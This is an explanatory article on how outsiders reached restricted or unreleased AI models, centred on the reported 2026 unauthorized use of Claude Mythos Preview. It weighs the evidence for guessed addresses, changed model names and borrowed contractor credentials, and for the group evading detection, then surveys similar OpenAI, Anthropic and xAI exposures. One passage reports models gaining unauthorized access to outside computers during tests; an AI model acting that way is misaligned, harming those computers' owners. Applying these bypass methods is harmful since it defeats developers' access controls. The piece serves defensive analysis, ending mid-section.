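# Social engineering and URL guessing as ways into restricted AI models

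## What a restricted AI model is and how access to it is controlled

A restricted AI model is one that its developer runs but opens only to chosen people or organisations. Anyone with an account and a payment card can use most commercial language models. The developer of a restricted model, or a partner acting for it, also keeps a list of who may send requests. AI companies also run internal tools, such as test versions of unreleased models, for their own staff and contractors. Outsiders have reached both kinds of system without permission, some of them without breaking any software. These people posed as someone entitled to enter, worked out an unpublished web address or model name, or used the access of a person who already had it.

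### Why developers hold some models back

Developers sometimes restrict a model because it is unfinished, but in the best-known cases of 2026 they restricted working models because hostile users could misuse them, especially for hacking.

Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the standard example. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names twelve launch partners: Anthropic itself; the large cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google; the hardware makers NVIDIA, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Just over 40 other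 organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to soon reach people with worse intentions, and it wanted defenders to find and fix the flaws first. The company had no plan to release Mythos Preview generally, and it said it would need better safeguards for detecting and blocking dangerous outputs before opening models of this class to everyone. Until then, protection depended in large part on limiting who had access.

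Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so, and that each new organisation had to meet its security requirements before gaining access. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report relayed in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile begun a limited preview of its own restricted model, announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). By June the leading developers were converging on "selective access" as a way to sell such models while controlling them, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

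In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a standing scheme with three tiers. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, every tier includes the Mythos models, and the tiers differ in how far the company relaxes its safeguards against hacking requests. Anyone who borrows or steals an approved account therefore gets both access to the models and fewer refusals from them.

### The path of a request

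Suppose a developer called Tallowmere runs a restricted model called heron-2, and an engineer at Larkfield, which makes hospital software, is approved to use it. Both companies are invented. The engineer's program sends heron-2 some code and asks it to list the code's flaws. Several steps have to happen before an answer comes back, and a mistake at any of them can let in the wrong person.

The request goes first to an endpoint, the network address at which a model or tool receives requests. Developers usually publish this address in their documentation, so its secrecy can't be relied on for protection. In the sample request in Anthropic's *Authentication*, the address identifies only the service, while the sender's key is in a header and the model's name is in the body. One model can also have several addresses. Claude Mythos Preview was available through Anthropic's own interface and three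 cloud platforms, which Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. For Anthropic's wider service on Amazon's cloud, AWS's *Making requests* describes the same interface with a different address and authentication method. A correct system applies equally strict checks to requests sent to any address that leads to the model, including old test addresses and those in a vendor environment (a system that an AI company provides to an outside firm working for it, or that such a firm runs).

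The request comes with a credential, which proves identity to the system. A program commonly uses an API key, a secret string that lets it use a service on an account's behalf. A person using a browser may log in with a password or a security key. After that, the browser may use a session token, a string that keeps the user logged in and works for anyone who has a copy.

Tallowmere's server now performs authentication, which means it checks who is making the request. The *Glossary* of digital identity terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines this as a claimant proving "possession and control" of something bound to an account. The server can check only possession, so if the Larkfield engineer pastes the key into a chat, the server will accept it from anyone who copies it. A correct system checks that the credential is genuine and has not expired or been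 revoked. When a key fails these checks, Anthropic's service returns status code 401, according to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*.

Authorization is a separate decision about whether this person or program may do what the request asks. Besides checking that the key is valid, the server has to connect the key with an account and the account with a set of permissions. On Anthropic's service, each key belongs to an organisation and normally resolves to a workspace, a subdivision of the customer's account. The server's reply identifies both, according to Anthropic's *API overview*. An administrator at an approved customer turns on the cyber programme for particular workspaces, but cannot turn it on for the default one. If the customer adds more people than its tier allows, every workspace loses the special access until the number comes down.

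A caller who passes authentication but fails authorization gets a different code, 403. MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, explains that logging in again will not help. In its example, the server recognises the sender of a request to delete a user but refuses because only an administrator may delete users. Many of the failures that matter for restricted models come from treating authentication and authorization as one check, so that any valid login gives access to everything behind it.

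Each request includes a model identifier, the name of the model that should answer, and the server needs to check separately that the caller is authorized to use that model. Larkfield's engineer may have permission for heron-2 but not for heron-3, which Tallowmere is still testing. If the server passes on any name it receives, the engineer can reach heron-3 by changing one character. Leaving heron-3 off the list of available models does not prevent this, because a caller can still type an unlisted name.

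The wording of a refusal also matters because a plain 403 can confirm that the requested resource exists. MDN notes that server owners may instead send 404 ("not found") to callers who should not know this. OpenAI's service has returned the message that a model "does not exist or you do not have access to it", which covers both possibilities. In *The model gpt-4o-audio does not exist*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, priyata.kaneria described receiving this message after an email from the company had listed the model as available until January 2027. Another user concluded that no model had ever had exactly that name. The ambiguous message can confuse honest customers, but it also keeps guessers from confirming that a name is right. It would not stop a correct guess if the authorization check were missing.

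If all the checks succeed, the server returns the model's answer to the caller, then logs the request. Every reply from Anthropic's interface, including errors, has a unique request ID that support staff can use to trace it. Customers can also retrieve usage records grouped by workspace, user and model. A good log records the account, model and time of each request, and includes refused requests, because a run of refused names is often the only trace of somebody guessing. Someone must then compare the log with the list of approved users. For this reason, Anthropic generally requires data retention in its cyber programme, though it exempts some organisations. On Amazon Bedrock, which does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, Anthropic admits only customers with such an exemption.

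### Who legitimately holds access

A developer's own researchers and engineers use its unreleased models daily, and its administrators can give other people access. Help-desk workers may never use the models, but an impostor who persuades one of them to reset a colleague's login gains all of that colleague's access.

Contractors often work in a vendor's environment. The AI company may see only the vendor's account in its logs, while the vendor hires and trains the people who use that account and is supposed to remove their access when they leave. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), a state agency, concluded in *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) that preview environments and vendor portals become part of the risk once outside partners share a highly capable model.

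Outside testers need access early, sometimes before a developer has finalized its controls, and they may need a version with fewer safeguards. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it named safety testers among the groups it planned to admit next. In its current rules, Anthropic tells companies that rely on an outside testing firm to have the firm apply in its own name, which at least gives Anthropic a record of who the testers are.

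Partner companies add the most people to the group with access. Existing Glasswing members move into the highest tier, which allows up to 25 approved users. If each of the roughly 200 member organisations made one application and filled every place, about 5,000 people would have access at that tier, though the real figure is not public. The middle tier allows 75 users per organisation. The lowest has no default limit, and on Anthropic's Team plans it covers every user in the customer's organisation. Any of these people, most of whom the developer has never met, could be deceived by a message or share access as a favour to a friend.

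Cloud resellers add more logins and staff. When Mythos Preview appeared on Amazon Bedrock, only organisations on an initial allow-list could use it. AWS said in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that account teams would contact those customers directly. This is an ordinary way to run a preview, but an impostor could exploit it because customers were expecting a message about access from someone they might not know.

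Developers try to contain this spread with least privilege, the rule that each account can access only what its task requires. Anthropic advises customers to keep each tier in its own workspace, role or cloud account, and to give no special access to employees who don't do security work. It also bars approved firms from passing the model on to clients. A security company may, with separate approval, use Claude on a client's behalf, but the client may not send prompts or see the raw output. Software enforces some of these rules, such as the limits on users. For others, including background checks on staff in the upper two tiers, the customer attests that it complies, so enforcement depends on the customer's honesty and care.

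### Three routes in

Social engineering is getting access by deceiving a person, or an AI agent acting for one, instead of breaking the software. Its usual aim is impersonation, which means posing as someone who is entitled to access. A common form is phishing, in which the victim types a password into an impostor's site and the attacker uses it on the real one. Because the password is real, the attacker can get in even when every check on the server works as designed. Phishing-resistant authentication methods, such as passkeys and hardware security keys, prevent this because they do not work on an impostor's site. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports that OpenAI has made hardware keys compulsory from 1 September 2026 for accounts in Daybreak, its restricted cybersecurity programme. Such keys do not help when a help desk registers the impostor's own key, or when a developer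 approves a customer applying under a false name.

URL guessing means working out an unpublished web address or identifier from the pattern of known ones and trying it. Security specialists have long called the underlying flaw "forced browsing". CIRCL's *CWE-425*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a failure to enforce authorization on all restricted addresses and recommends checking authorization at each access. *API 05:2023 — Broken function level authorization* covers the related case in which an ordinary user reaches an administrator's function by knowing its address or changing a parameter, and recommends denying all access by default. A correct guess reveals where something is, but it gives entry only if the server fails to check who is making the request or what they are allowed to do.

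The third route is insider access, in which an employee or contractor with legitimate access misuses it, lends it or has it stolen. Authentication and authorization may both work correctly in these cases, so the defender has to rely on narrow permissions and on noticing unusual behaviour in the logs.

Real cases combine these routes. In April 2026, outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor environment, apparently by guessing its address and with some help from a contractor's employee, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Phishing an employee likewise belongs under both impersonation and insider access. The labels are useful mainly for identifying which check failed.

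### Weight theft and jailbreaking

Stealing a model's weights and breaking into a hosted model call for different remedies. The weights are the numbers a model acquired in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model on other machines. Requests to that copy don't pass through the developer's endpoint, so the developer can't log them or stop them by closing an account. The developer has to prevent the theft by guarding the places where the weights are stored and watching for large transfers out of them. If an intruder has only gained access to a hosted model, the developer can end that access immediately by revoking the credential or closing the address, but can't take back any answers the intruder has already obtained.

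Jailbreaking means writing prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. The person doing it may be a paying customer who is allowed to send requests, so a stricter login wouldn't stop them. Developers respond by training the model further and by using classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content.

Both problems arise in accounts with relaxed safeguards. it-daily reports a test in which OpenAI's standard GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards on, answered 1.5 percent of the requests, while the restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3 percent. An intruder using someone else's account for a model like GPT-5.5-Cyber would need a jailbreak much less. Anthropic still prohibits some uses in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks.

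### The kinds of evidence

Most public knowledge of unauthorized access to AI systems comes from case reports, meaning news stories, company statements and official bulletins. The developer or its vendor holds the logs that would show what happened and has little reason to publish them, so outsiders usually learn of an intrusion only when a participant talks to a reporter or the company discloses it. Even Cal-CSIC, which runs a channel for reporting AI safety incidents, relied on Reuters and Anthropic's assurances for its account of the April incident, and its bulletin dates the launch of Mythos Preview a week late. A case report can establish that a route worked once, but not how many other people tried it and failed, or succeeded and kept quiet.

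Other evidence fills part of the gap. Researchers can calculate from theory how many possible guesses fit a naming pattern. Server logs and internet-wide measurements count real attempts, though usually against ordinary websites. Experiments on staff and AI agents measure how often deception succeeds under conditions the researchers chose. Records of false identities come from real attempts but include only impostors who were caught. Tests of defences measure how well a control stops the attacks the testers thought to try.

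## The unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg News reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview for two weeks without Anthropic's permission. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter, and screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

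Many other outlets covered the case within days, but most repeated Bloomberg's reporting. The blogger Kyars (2026) traced the coverage on 25 April and listed The Verge, The CyberWire, TechRadar and The Next Web as summaries of Bloomberg's article. Kyars also asked anyone who claimed greater precision to show their evidence. Several articles that agree may therefore amount to a single source. Anthropic was also in a position to know what had happened, but its public statements in April were short.

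### From the announcement to the end of the access

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April. The group reportedly got in the same day and used the model regularly from then on. When Bloomberg published its article two weeks later, Anthropic responded that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through one of its vendor environments. It said it had no evidence that its core systems were affected or that the activity extended beyond that environment.

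According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group still had access to the model when Bloomberg went to press. It had apparently lost that access by 28 April, a week later, when a Cal-CSIC bulletin relayed Anthropic's assurance that the unauthorized access "has been revoked" and that the company had no other concerns about access control.

On 21 April Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating, which left open whether anyone had gained unauthorized access. By 28 April it had assured California that it had revoked such access, in effect confirming that unauthorized people had reached the model. It had not confirmed how they did so.

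Cal-CSIC also put the number of intruders at three, while news reports described a "handful" or a "small group". It attributed the figure to open-source reporting, meaning published material. The only news story on its source list is a Reuters report on Bloomberg's story, although the list also includes analysis from the security firms Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks. The figure may be right, but Cal-CSIC does not appear to have counted the intruders itself. It could also be consistent with a larger forum in which only a few members used the model.

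### The reported chain of events

The published accounts describe a sequence in which each step made the next one possible. The steps have very different support.

| Reported step | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Outsiders reached the model through a vendor environment | Anthropic named this route in its first statement and later reported the access revoked |
| They belonged to a private Discord group that tracked unreleased models | Bloomberg's anonymous source |
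| One member worked for an Anthropic contractor | The same source, who was that member |
| The group learned Anthropic's naming conventions from the Mercor breach | News reports based on Bloomberg, though not all of them include it |
| The group guessed the model's location | Bloomberg's anonymous source |
| The system accepted the group's requests | The live demonstration, and indirectly Anthropic's assurance |
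| The group only had to change a model name | A security executive's comment |
| The group used stolen, shared or leftover credentials | Later commentary |

Discord is a chat service where anyone can set up a private group. The group in this case collected information about unreleased AI models and used bots to search GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, according to Gizmodo. Such a search is legal, and it can reveal unannounced products because programmers sometimes mention them in published code. People with this hobby would already know a lot about how AI companies name things.

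A live demonstration is better evidence than a screenshot, which anyone can fake. It shows that at least one person could get answers from the system that day, but not when the group first got in or how it found the address. It would have looked much the same whether the person had guessed an unprotected address or logged in with a contractor's account. Public knowledge of the method and the 7 April date depends on what the participant told Bloomberg.

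### What the Mercor breach contributed

Mercor recruits people to give the feedback that AI companies use to train their models. It handles data from those companies and the personal details of the people it recruits. Attackers alleged that they broke into Mercor in early 2026 and took a large amount of both.

According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a hacking group called TeamPCP first compromised LiteLLM, an open-source program that many companies build into their AI software. Another group, Lapsus$, then used that compromise to get into Mercor, which it had deliberately targeted. The attackers allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Several class actions followed, and Meta paused its contracts with Mercor.

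The stolen Mercor data mattered in the Mythos case because it contained information about Anthropic's past practices. Quiroz-Gutierrez and Tom's Hardware both report that the Discord group used this information to work out where the new model was likely to be. In their accounts, the data revealed naming patterns, not a password or key to Mythos Preview. The hackers who stole the data and the hobbyists who used Mythos were different people, and neither article suggests that they worked together.

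It is harder to judge how much the stolen data mattered. The Next Web attributes the guess entirely to the group's familiarity with the address formats of Anthropic's other models and doesn't mention Mercor. Kyars credits the Mercor detail to The Verge and TechRadar, while Gizmodo includes it in a summary of what Bloomberg's source described. A group that spent its time studying unreleased models might have guessed correctly without the data. But a breached contractor's files might reveal names used in a vendor's private environment that public documentation might not.

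If the link to the Mercor breach is real, Anthropic had some warning. Nolan (2026) reported on the breach in Fortune on 2 April, five days before Mythos Preview launched. By then, any developer whose files Mercor held could have assumed that outsiders knew its naming conventions. Changing the names would have delayed outsiders a little, though a sound system doesn't depend on keeping them secret.

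Some commentators gave Mercor a larger role than the reporting supports. Tom's Hardware concluded that Anthropic "was breached because of a breach at Mercor", and traced the fault further back to allegedly fake security credentials that LiteLLM had obtained from a company called Delve. Breached.company's *Mythos Inside* said the group entered through Mercor's "backdoor". In the fuller accounts, the group needed a contractor's access as well as the model's location. Neither The Next Web nor Quiroz-Gutierrez names the vendor whose environment the group used, so neither reports that it entered through Mercor's own systems.

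### A guessed address or a changed model name

Most accounts describe guessing a web address as the decisive step. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* quotes Bloomberg's phrase "educated guess" about the model's online location and says the guess was based on the address formats of other Anthropic models.

Shane Fry, the chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, gave a different version in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, writing that the users got in "reportedly by just changing a model name". The word "reportedly" presents the claim as something Fry had heard, not as a finding from an investigation.

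The two versions describe different faults. Suppose Tallowmere, the invented developer from earlier, hires an outside firm, Brackenhill, whose staff log in to a vendor environment to rate heron-2's answers. If heron-3 is at a separate, unlisted address in the same environment, somebody who works out the address can try it, and the fault is that the address lacks a proper check. If both models share an address, a Brackenhill employee can change the model identifier in an ordinary request, and the fault is a missing authorization check on the model.

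Who is responsible may also depend on the flaw. An unprotected address might be the fault of a vendor that runs its own environment. A missing check on model identifiers is more likely the fault of whoever runs the server that passes requests to the models, which could be the developer or a cloud company.

Both versions could be true. Some services include the model identifier in the web address, so changing the name and guessing the address are the same act. A reporter who heard this from a participant could fairly describe it either way. The phrase "online location" in the early reports is too vague to settle the question, but a log of the group's requests would.

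### Whose access the group used

The Next Web reported that a person currently employed at a contractor appeared to have been involved "at least in part" in the group's access. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* relays a more specific account from TechCrunch, in which the group relied on the "access" of the person Bloomberg had interviewed. By these accounts, the main witness was also a participant. They know what happened better than any outsider, but they could lose their job and so have good reason to play down their own part and the harm done.

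Later writers replaced the vague word "access" with more definite ones:

- Botcrawl wrote of a worker's "valid credentials", which fits with an insider who used or lent their own login.
- Rankiteo's *Anthropic and Microsoft* described "shared contractor accounts and API keys". That would mean several people at the vendor used the same login, so that a log could not show which of them had made a request.
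- PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* referred to "compromised contractor credentials", a phrase that normally implies theft.
- Breached.company wrote that the contractor's credentials "still functioned", as if someone should already have cancelled them.

These versions can't all be right. The theft version fits the evidence worst, because the contractor was a member of the group and spoke for it to the press. The leftover-credentials version conflicts with The Next Web's description of the person as currently employed, and Breached.company also dates the launch to 10 April, three days late. Shared accounts are common enough in outsourced work to be plausible, but the earlier reports don't mention them. The most likely explanation is the simplest one, that an insider with legitimate access to some Anthropic systems used it to reach a model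 they weren't authorized to use.

If the insider's own login opened the model, the other members still needed a way to use it. The insider could have shared a password, key or session token, or run requests for them. Alternatively, the address might have worked for anyone who found it, in which case the contractor mainly contributed knowledge. Tom's Hardware reports that the worker got in first and then opened the model to "colleagues", but doesn't explain how. The method matters to a defender because, in the Brackenhill example, stricter permissions would stop the employee who types in heron-3's address but not one who is entitled to use heron-3 and lends the login to a friend.

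None of the better-sourced accounts describes anyone deceiving a help desk, sending a phishing message or posing as an approved customer, although Tom's Hardware presents the case as a lesson in social engineering. If an insider lent the login, whoever used it was technically impersonating the insider, but with the insider's consent. The case is better evidence about insider access and guessable names than about deception.

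### What the group did with the model

Bloomberg's source said the group had used Mythos Preview regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Gizmodo quotes the source as saying that its members were "interested in playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them". Tom's Hardware reports that they gave it simple tasks such as building websites.

The source presented the group's choice of tasks as a sign of harmless curiosity, but according to Tom's Hardware the group was also trying to keep Anthropic from noticing and shutting off its access. The group may have had both motives. If it was hiding, it assumed that Anthropic watched more closely for suspicious requests than for unfamiliar users. A program that screens for hacking would not flag a request for a simple website, whoever sent it.

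Outsiders can't verify that the group never asked for anything dangerous. A participant can choose what to show a reporter, and a single demonstration can't account for two weeks of use. The complete record, if one exists, is in the logs of Anthropic, its vendor or a cloud company. Anthropic's published assurances cover where the activity spread and whether it has ended, but not what the group asked the model to do.

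The group could have been dangerous even without hacking skills. The Next Web reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to search overnight for flaws that let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, and had complete, working exploits by morning. It also argued that good intentions are "not a reliable safeguard" with such a tool.

The group also claimed to have reached other unreleased Anthropic models, according to Business Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos breached! Unauthorised access raises security concerns* (2026). The evidence for this claim is weaker than the evidence for access to Mythos Preview, since Anthropic's later assurance about revoked access refers only to Mythos. Anthropic also said the activity stayed within one vendor environment, but that doesn't rule out the claim, because one environment can contain several models. If the claim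 is true, the missing check affected more than one model, and the fault was probably in the environment's design rather than in a hurried launch.

### How the matter came to light

Anthropic's critics objected that the public, and perhaps the company, learned of the intrusion from a journalist. The online outlet Yellow made the charge in the title of an article, *Claude Mythos Accessed By Discord Group For 2 Weeks Before Anthropic Noticed*. The two weeks are the time between the two dates in Bloomberg's account, 7 and 21 April.

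The charge is plausible but not quite proven. In its first statement, Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that the news prompted the inquiry, but it did not say when it had first seen signs of the group. Anthropic might have already known and kept quiet while it investigated, but it would have had to leave the intruders connected to a model it considered too dangerous to release. If the group still had access when Bloomberg published, as Quiroz-Gutierrez relays, either Anthropic's monitoring had missed the group or the company had not acted on what it saw.

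Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems. This is relevant to concerns that intruders might have stolen the model's weights, read customers' data or reached other parts of the company. It doesn't resolve the objection about Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic had restricted the model because of what people could do by sending it requests, and they could do that from the vendor's environment without touching anything else. Finding "no evidence" also depends on how much the logs recorded and how far the investigation had got, and Anthropic gave this reply when the investigation was just beginning.

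The Next Web described the case as "a vendor security failure as much as a model governance failure", because the group had exploited a gap between Anthropic's controls and those of its vendor. That description is fair, but the developer still shares responsibility, because it decides which outside firms can reach a restricted model and can make secure handling a condition of access. Anthropic also had reasons to stress the distinction between its own controls and the vendor's. It was suing the US Department of Defense, which had blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk, and its case rested in part on the argument that it rigorously controlled access to its most capable models. The Next Web noted that the intrusion strengthened the case of officials who doubted this.

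### Developments after April

On 2 June, six weeks after Bloomberg's article, Anthropic announced the expansion of Project Glasswing to about 200 organisations. It declined to name the new members, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Withholding the names makes it harder for an impostor to choose whom to imitate, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the new members protect their access.

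David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, had told Quiroz-Gutierrez in April that a leak "was bound to happen". He reasoned that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that each additional person raised the odds of someone letting in an outsider. That reasoning is sound, but it only partly fits this case, because the reported route ran through a contractor working for Anthropic rather than through a partner company. Reducing the number of partners would not remove the risk from a developer's own contractors.

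Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, discusses three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to other people's computers during security tests. A misconfiguration in a third-party evaluation environment had let the models reach the internet. Unlike in the April case, nobody had broken in to use the models, but the incidents show that an error in an outside firm's environment can also defeat restrictions on what a model can reach. Anthropic promised an in-depth analysis and planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A similarly detailed account of the April case could resolve most of the disputes about the address, the credentials and the other models.

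### What one case can and cannot establish

The Mythos case shows that people outside an approved list could use a restricted model, and Anthropic's own assurances support this. There is good but less certain evidence that they did so for about two weeks, starting on the first day, with help from someone inside a contractor. A developer can take this seriously without knowing which version of the guess is correct, because in every version a system responded to people who should not have had access.

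One case is not enough to estimate how often such intrusions happen, and this one became public only when a participant talked. A single published case could reflect about ten intrusions if one successful group in ten speaks to a reporter, or only one if every group does. The Mythos reports give no basis for choosing between these assumptions.

Lindner drew a much stronger conclusion, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum had got in, "it's already been breached by China". A state's hackers could plausibly do what hobbyists did, but Lindner offered no evidence that they had. PointGuard AI nevertheless counted a security chief's view about exposure to hostile states, apparently Lindner's, among its reasons for rating the incident as more serious, so its rating rests partly on an informed guess.

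Public databases do not solve the counting problem either. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to help classify AI-related events in the news. Its entry *Unauthorized Access and Global Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI Model* (2026) acknowledges that unauthorized users had breached the preview system, but classes the event as a "hazard" rather than an "incident", on the ground that no harm had occurred. A researcher who counted only incidents would therefore leave out the unauthorized use of Mythos Preview.

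## Other unreleased models and internal AI systems reached without permission

The dispute over how the Discord group reached Mythos Preview may never be settled, because Anthropic has not published the logs. Several other cases are clearer because the company admitted the fault or an outside researcher examined it. In most of them, a developer's own staff accidentally exposed a model, a collection of files or a key. In the others, someone set out to break in or to let other people in.

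### OpenAI models that outsiders reached by name

On Friday 1 November 2024, users found they could reach an unreleased OpenAI model by changing one parameter in a web address. It appeared to be the full version of o1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. OpenAI had added a weaker version, o1-preview, to ChatGPT in September. The access lasted about two hours, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s o1 model leaked on Friday and it is wild*. In that time, users had the model solve an image puzzle and describe a picture of a rocket launch in detail.

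OpenAI told Tom's Guide that it had been "preparing limited external access" to o1 and "ran into an issue", which it had since fixed. Tangermann obtained the same statement for the news site Futurism (*OpenAI Accidentally Leaked Its Upcoming o1 Model*). The company admitted a fault involving o1 but had not confirmed that users had reached the full version.

As in the invented case of heron-3, the site apparently accepted a model's name without checking whether the customer was allowed to use it. OpenAI's statement suggests that its engineers connected o1 to the public service before they enforced the access limits. The outsider needed only the model's name, which OpenAI had announced two months earlier.

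Shane Fry's version of the Mythos intrusion, in which the users just changed a model name, involves the same kind of fault. The o1 case shows a leading developer making this mistake, which makes Fry's version more believable but doesn't confirm it.

In April 2026, some OpenAI customers could select an unreleased model without typing its name. The model menu in Codex, the company's programming tool, briefly listed GPT-5.5 along with internal names such as oai-2.1 and arcanine. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 22 April that some customers with Pro accounts had seen the list and that a few had run prompts before it disappeared. One said GPT-5.5 took three minutes to fix a problem that had held them up for four hours. OpenAI released the model within two days of the report.

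Other accounts differ on how many people saw the menu. The newsletter Universe of AI described GPT-5.5 as the default choice for all users, free and paid. Windows Report's *GPT-5.5 Release Date Looks Set for Today* (2026) agrees with PiunikaWeb but took the story from it, so it adds no independent support. According to King of Computer Media's *About to Be Released?* (2026), OpenAI withdrew the names within hours, reset customers' usage quotas and gave no formal explanation. That article's examples of users' tests are social media posts from 19 and 20 April, at least a day before the menu appeared by PiunikaWeb's timing, so some of the praise may be for a different model. PiunikaWeb's narrower claim, that some Pro customers briefly saw the list, is the safest.

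A server can refuse requests for an unreleased model even if the menu lists it. If customers did get answers from GPT-5.5, the authorization check on the model was missing too. They had no sure way to tell which model had answered them, and their impressions of its speed are weak evidence. King of Computer Media says somebody mistakenly sent an internal list of test models to the public system. This would explain what users saw, but the site cites nobody at OpenAI. Some users suspected that OpenAI was deliberately teasing the model before launch, in which case no access control had failed.

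Model names also leak through public code and screenshots. In the weeks before GPT-5.4 was released, two proposed changes to OpenAI's public Codex code mentioned it by name, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Accidentally Leaks GPT-5.4 (And We Tested It)*. OpenAI erased both within hours, and an employee posted and then deleted a screenshot of the model in a menu. Bots like those the Mythos group reportedly ran on GitHub could easily copy a name within a few hours.

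### Anthropic's unpublished files

The exposure at Anthropic in March 2026 involved documents, and no outsider reached a model through it. Anthropic kept the text, images and other files for its website in a content management system that required no login and made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private. Staff had apparently forgotten to do this for some files they did not mean to publish.

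Anyone who knew how to query the system could list its files and download them without guessing each address. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that nearly 3,000 unpublished files were accessible this way. Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, counted them after Fortune asked him to review the material. Many were discarded banners and logos. Others described a private retreat for European chief executives and an unreleased model that Anthropic considered its most capable yet.

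Anthropic closed access to the files on 26 March, after Fortune alerted it. It is not publicly known how long they had been open. The company attributed the lapse to "human error in the CMS configuration" and described the files as early drafts that did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture.

That description may be accurate, but the drafts could still have helped an intruder. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 March, a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that one draft gave the new model's internal names as "Mythos" and "Capybara". Anyone trying to guess the model's identifier could have started from these names before launch day, though none of the main accounts of the April intrusion describes the Discord group using them.

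The same Fortune article covered a second accident, in which Anthropic included about 500,000 lines of internal source code, across roughly 1,900 files, in a release of its programming tool Claude Code. A spokesperson blamed a packaging mistake and said it was "not a security breach". That is right in the ordinary sense, because nobody broke in, but competitors and hackers can still study the code.

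Nolan recalls a similar accident in 2018, when a public file listing the pages on Apple's website revealed the names of new iPhones hours before their launch. She argues that AI programming tools now make such material easier to find, because they can search a large collection of files and spot naming conventions that a person might miss.

### Two leaked keys to xAI's private models

In 2025, employees twice left API keys for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in public code on GitHub. On 1 May, KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported the first leak. The key belonged to a member of xAI's technical staff and gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models. Some were unreleased versions of Grok, the company's chatbot, and others appeared to have been trained on internal data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Musk's other companies.

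An outsider needed only to find the key and copy it. Restricting the key to the models the employee needed for work and cancelling it promptly after it leaked could have limited the damage, but nobody did either.

GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for exposed keys, had sent an automatic alert on 2 March to the employee, but apparently not to anyone responsible for correcting the mistake. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The team asked it to file the report through xAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. The code disappeared from GitHub within hours. xAI did not answer KrebsOnSecurity's request for comment.

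The second leak came on 13 July, when an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the US government's cost-cutting body, published a script that contained a working xAI key. The key gave access to at least 52 models, including one that xAI had created only four days earlier, according to a second article by KrebsOnSecurity (2025). Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys emailed the employee, who had worked for several of Musk's companies, and the code soon came down. The key still worked when the article appeared the next day. Deleting the file does not remove copies that other people have already made, so the owner has to revoke the key.

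KrebsOnSecurity described the person behind the first leak as an xAI employee in May, but as "another DOGE employee" in July. Both could be true, since people moved between Musk's companies and DOGE, but the difference affects who should have supervised the key.

Neither article reports that a hostile outsider used the models. Caturegli warned that private models might reveal details of the data xAI used to train them, and GitGuardian's marketing chief, Carole Winqwist, said attackers could use such access for further attacks. xAI has not published the logs that would show whether either happened.

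### Deliberate leaks and intrusions

Artists testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, opened it to the public on 26 November 2024. OpenAI had invited them as testers and "creative partners". In an open letter, they accused the company of using them for publicity and unpaid work (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*). They then put a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where any visitor could type a description and get a video clip.

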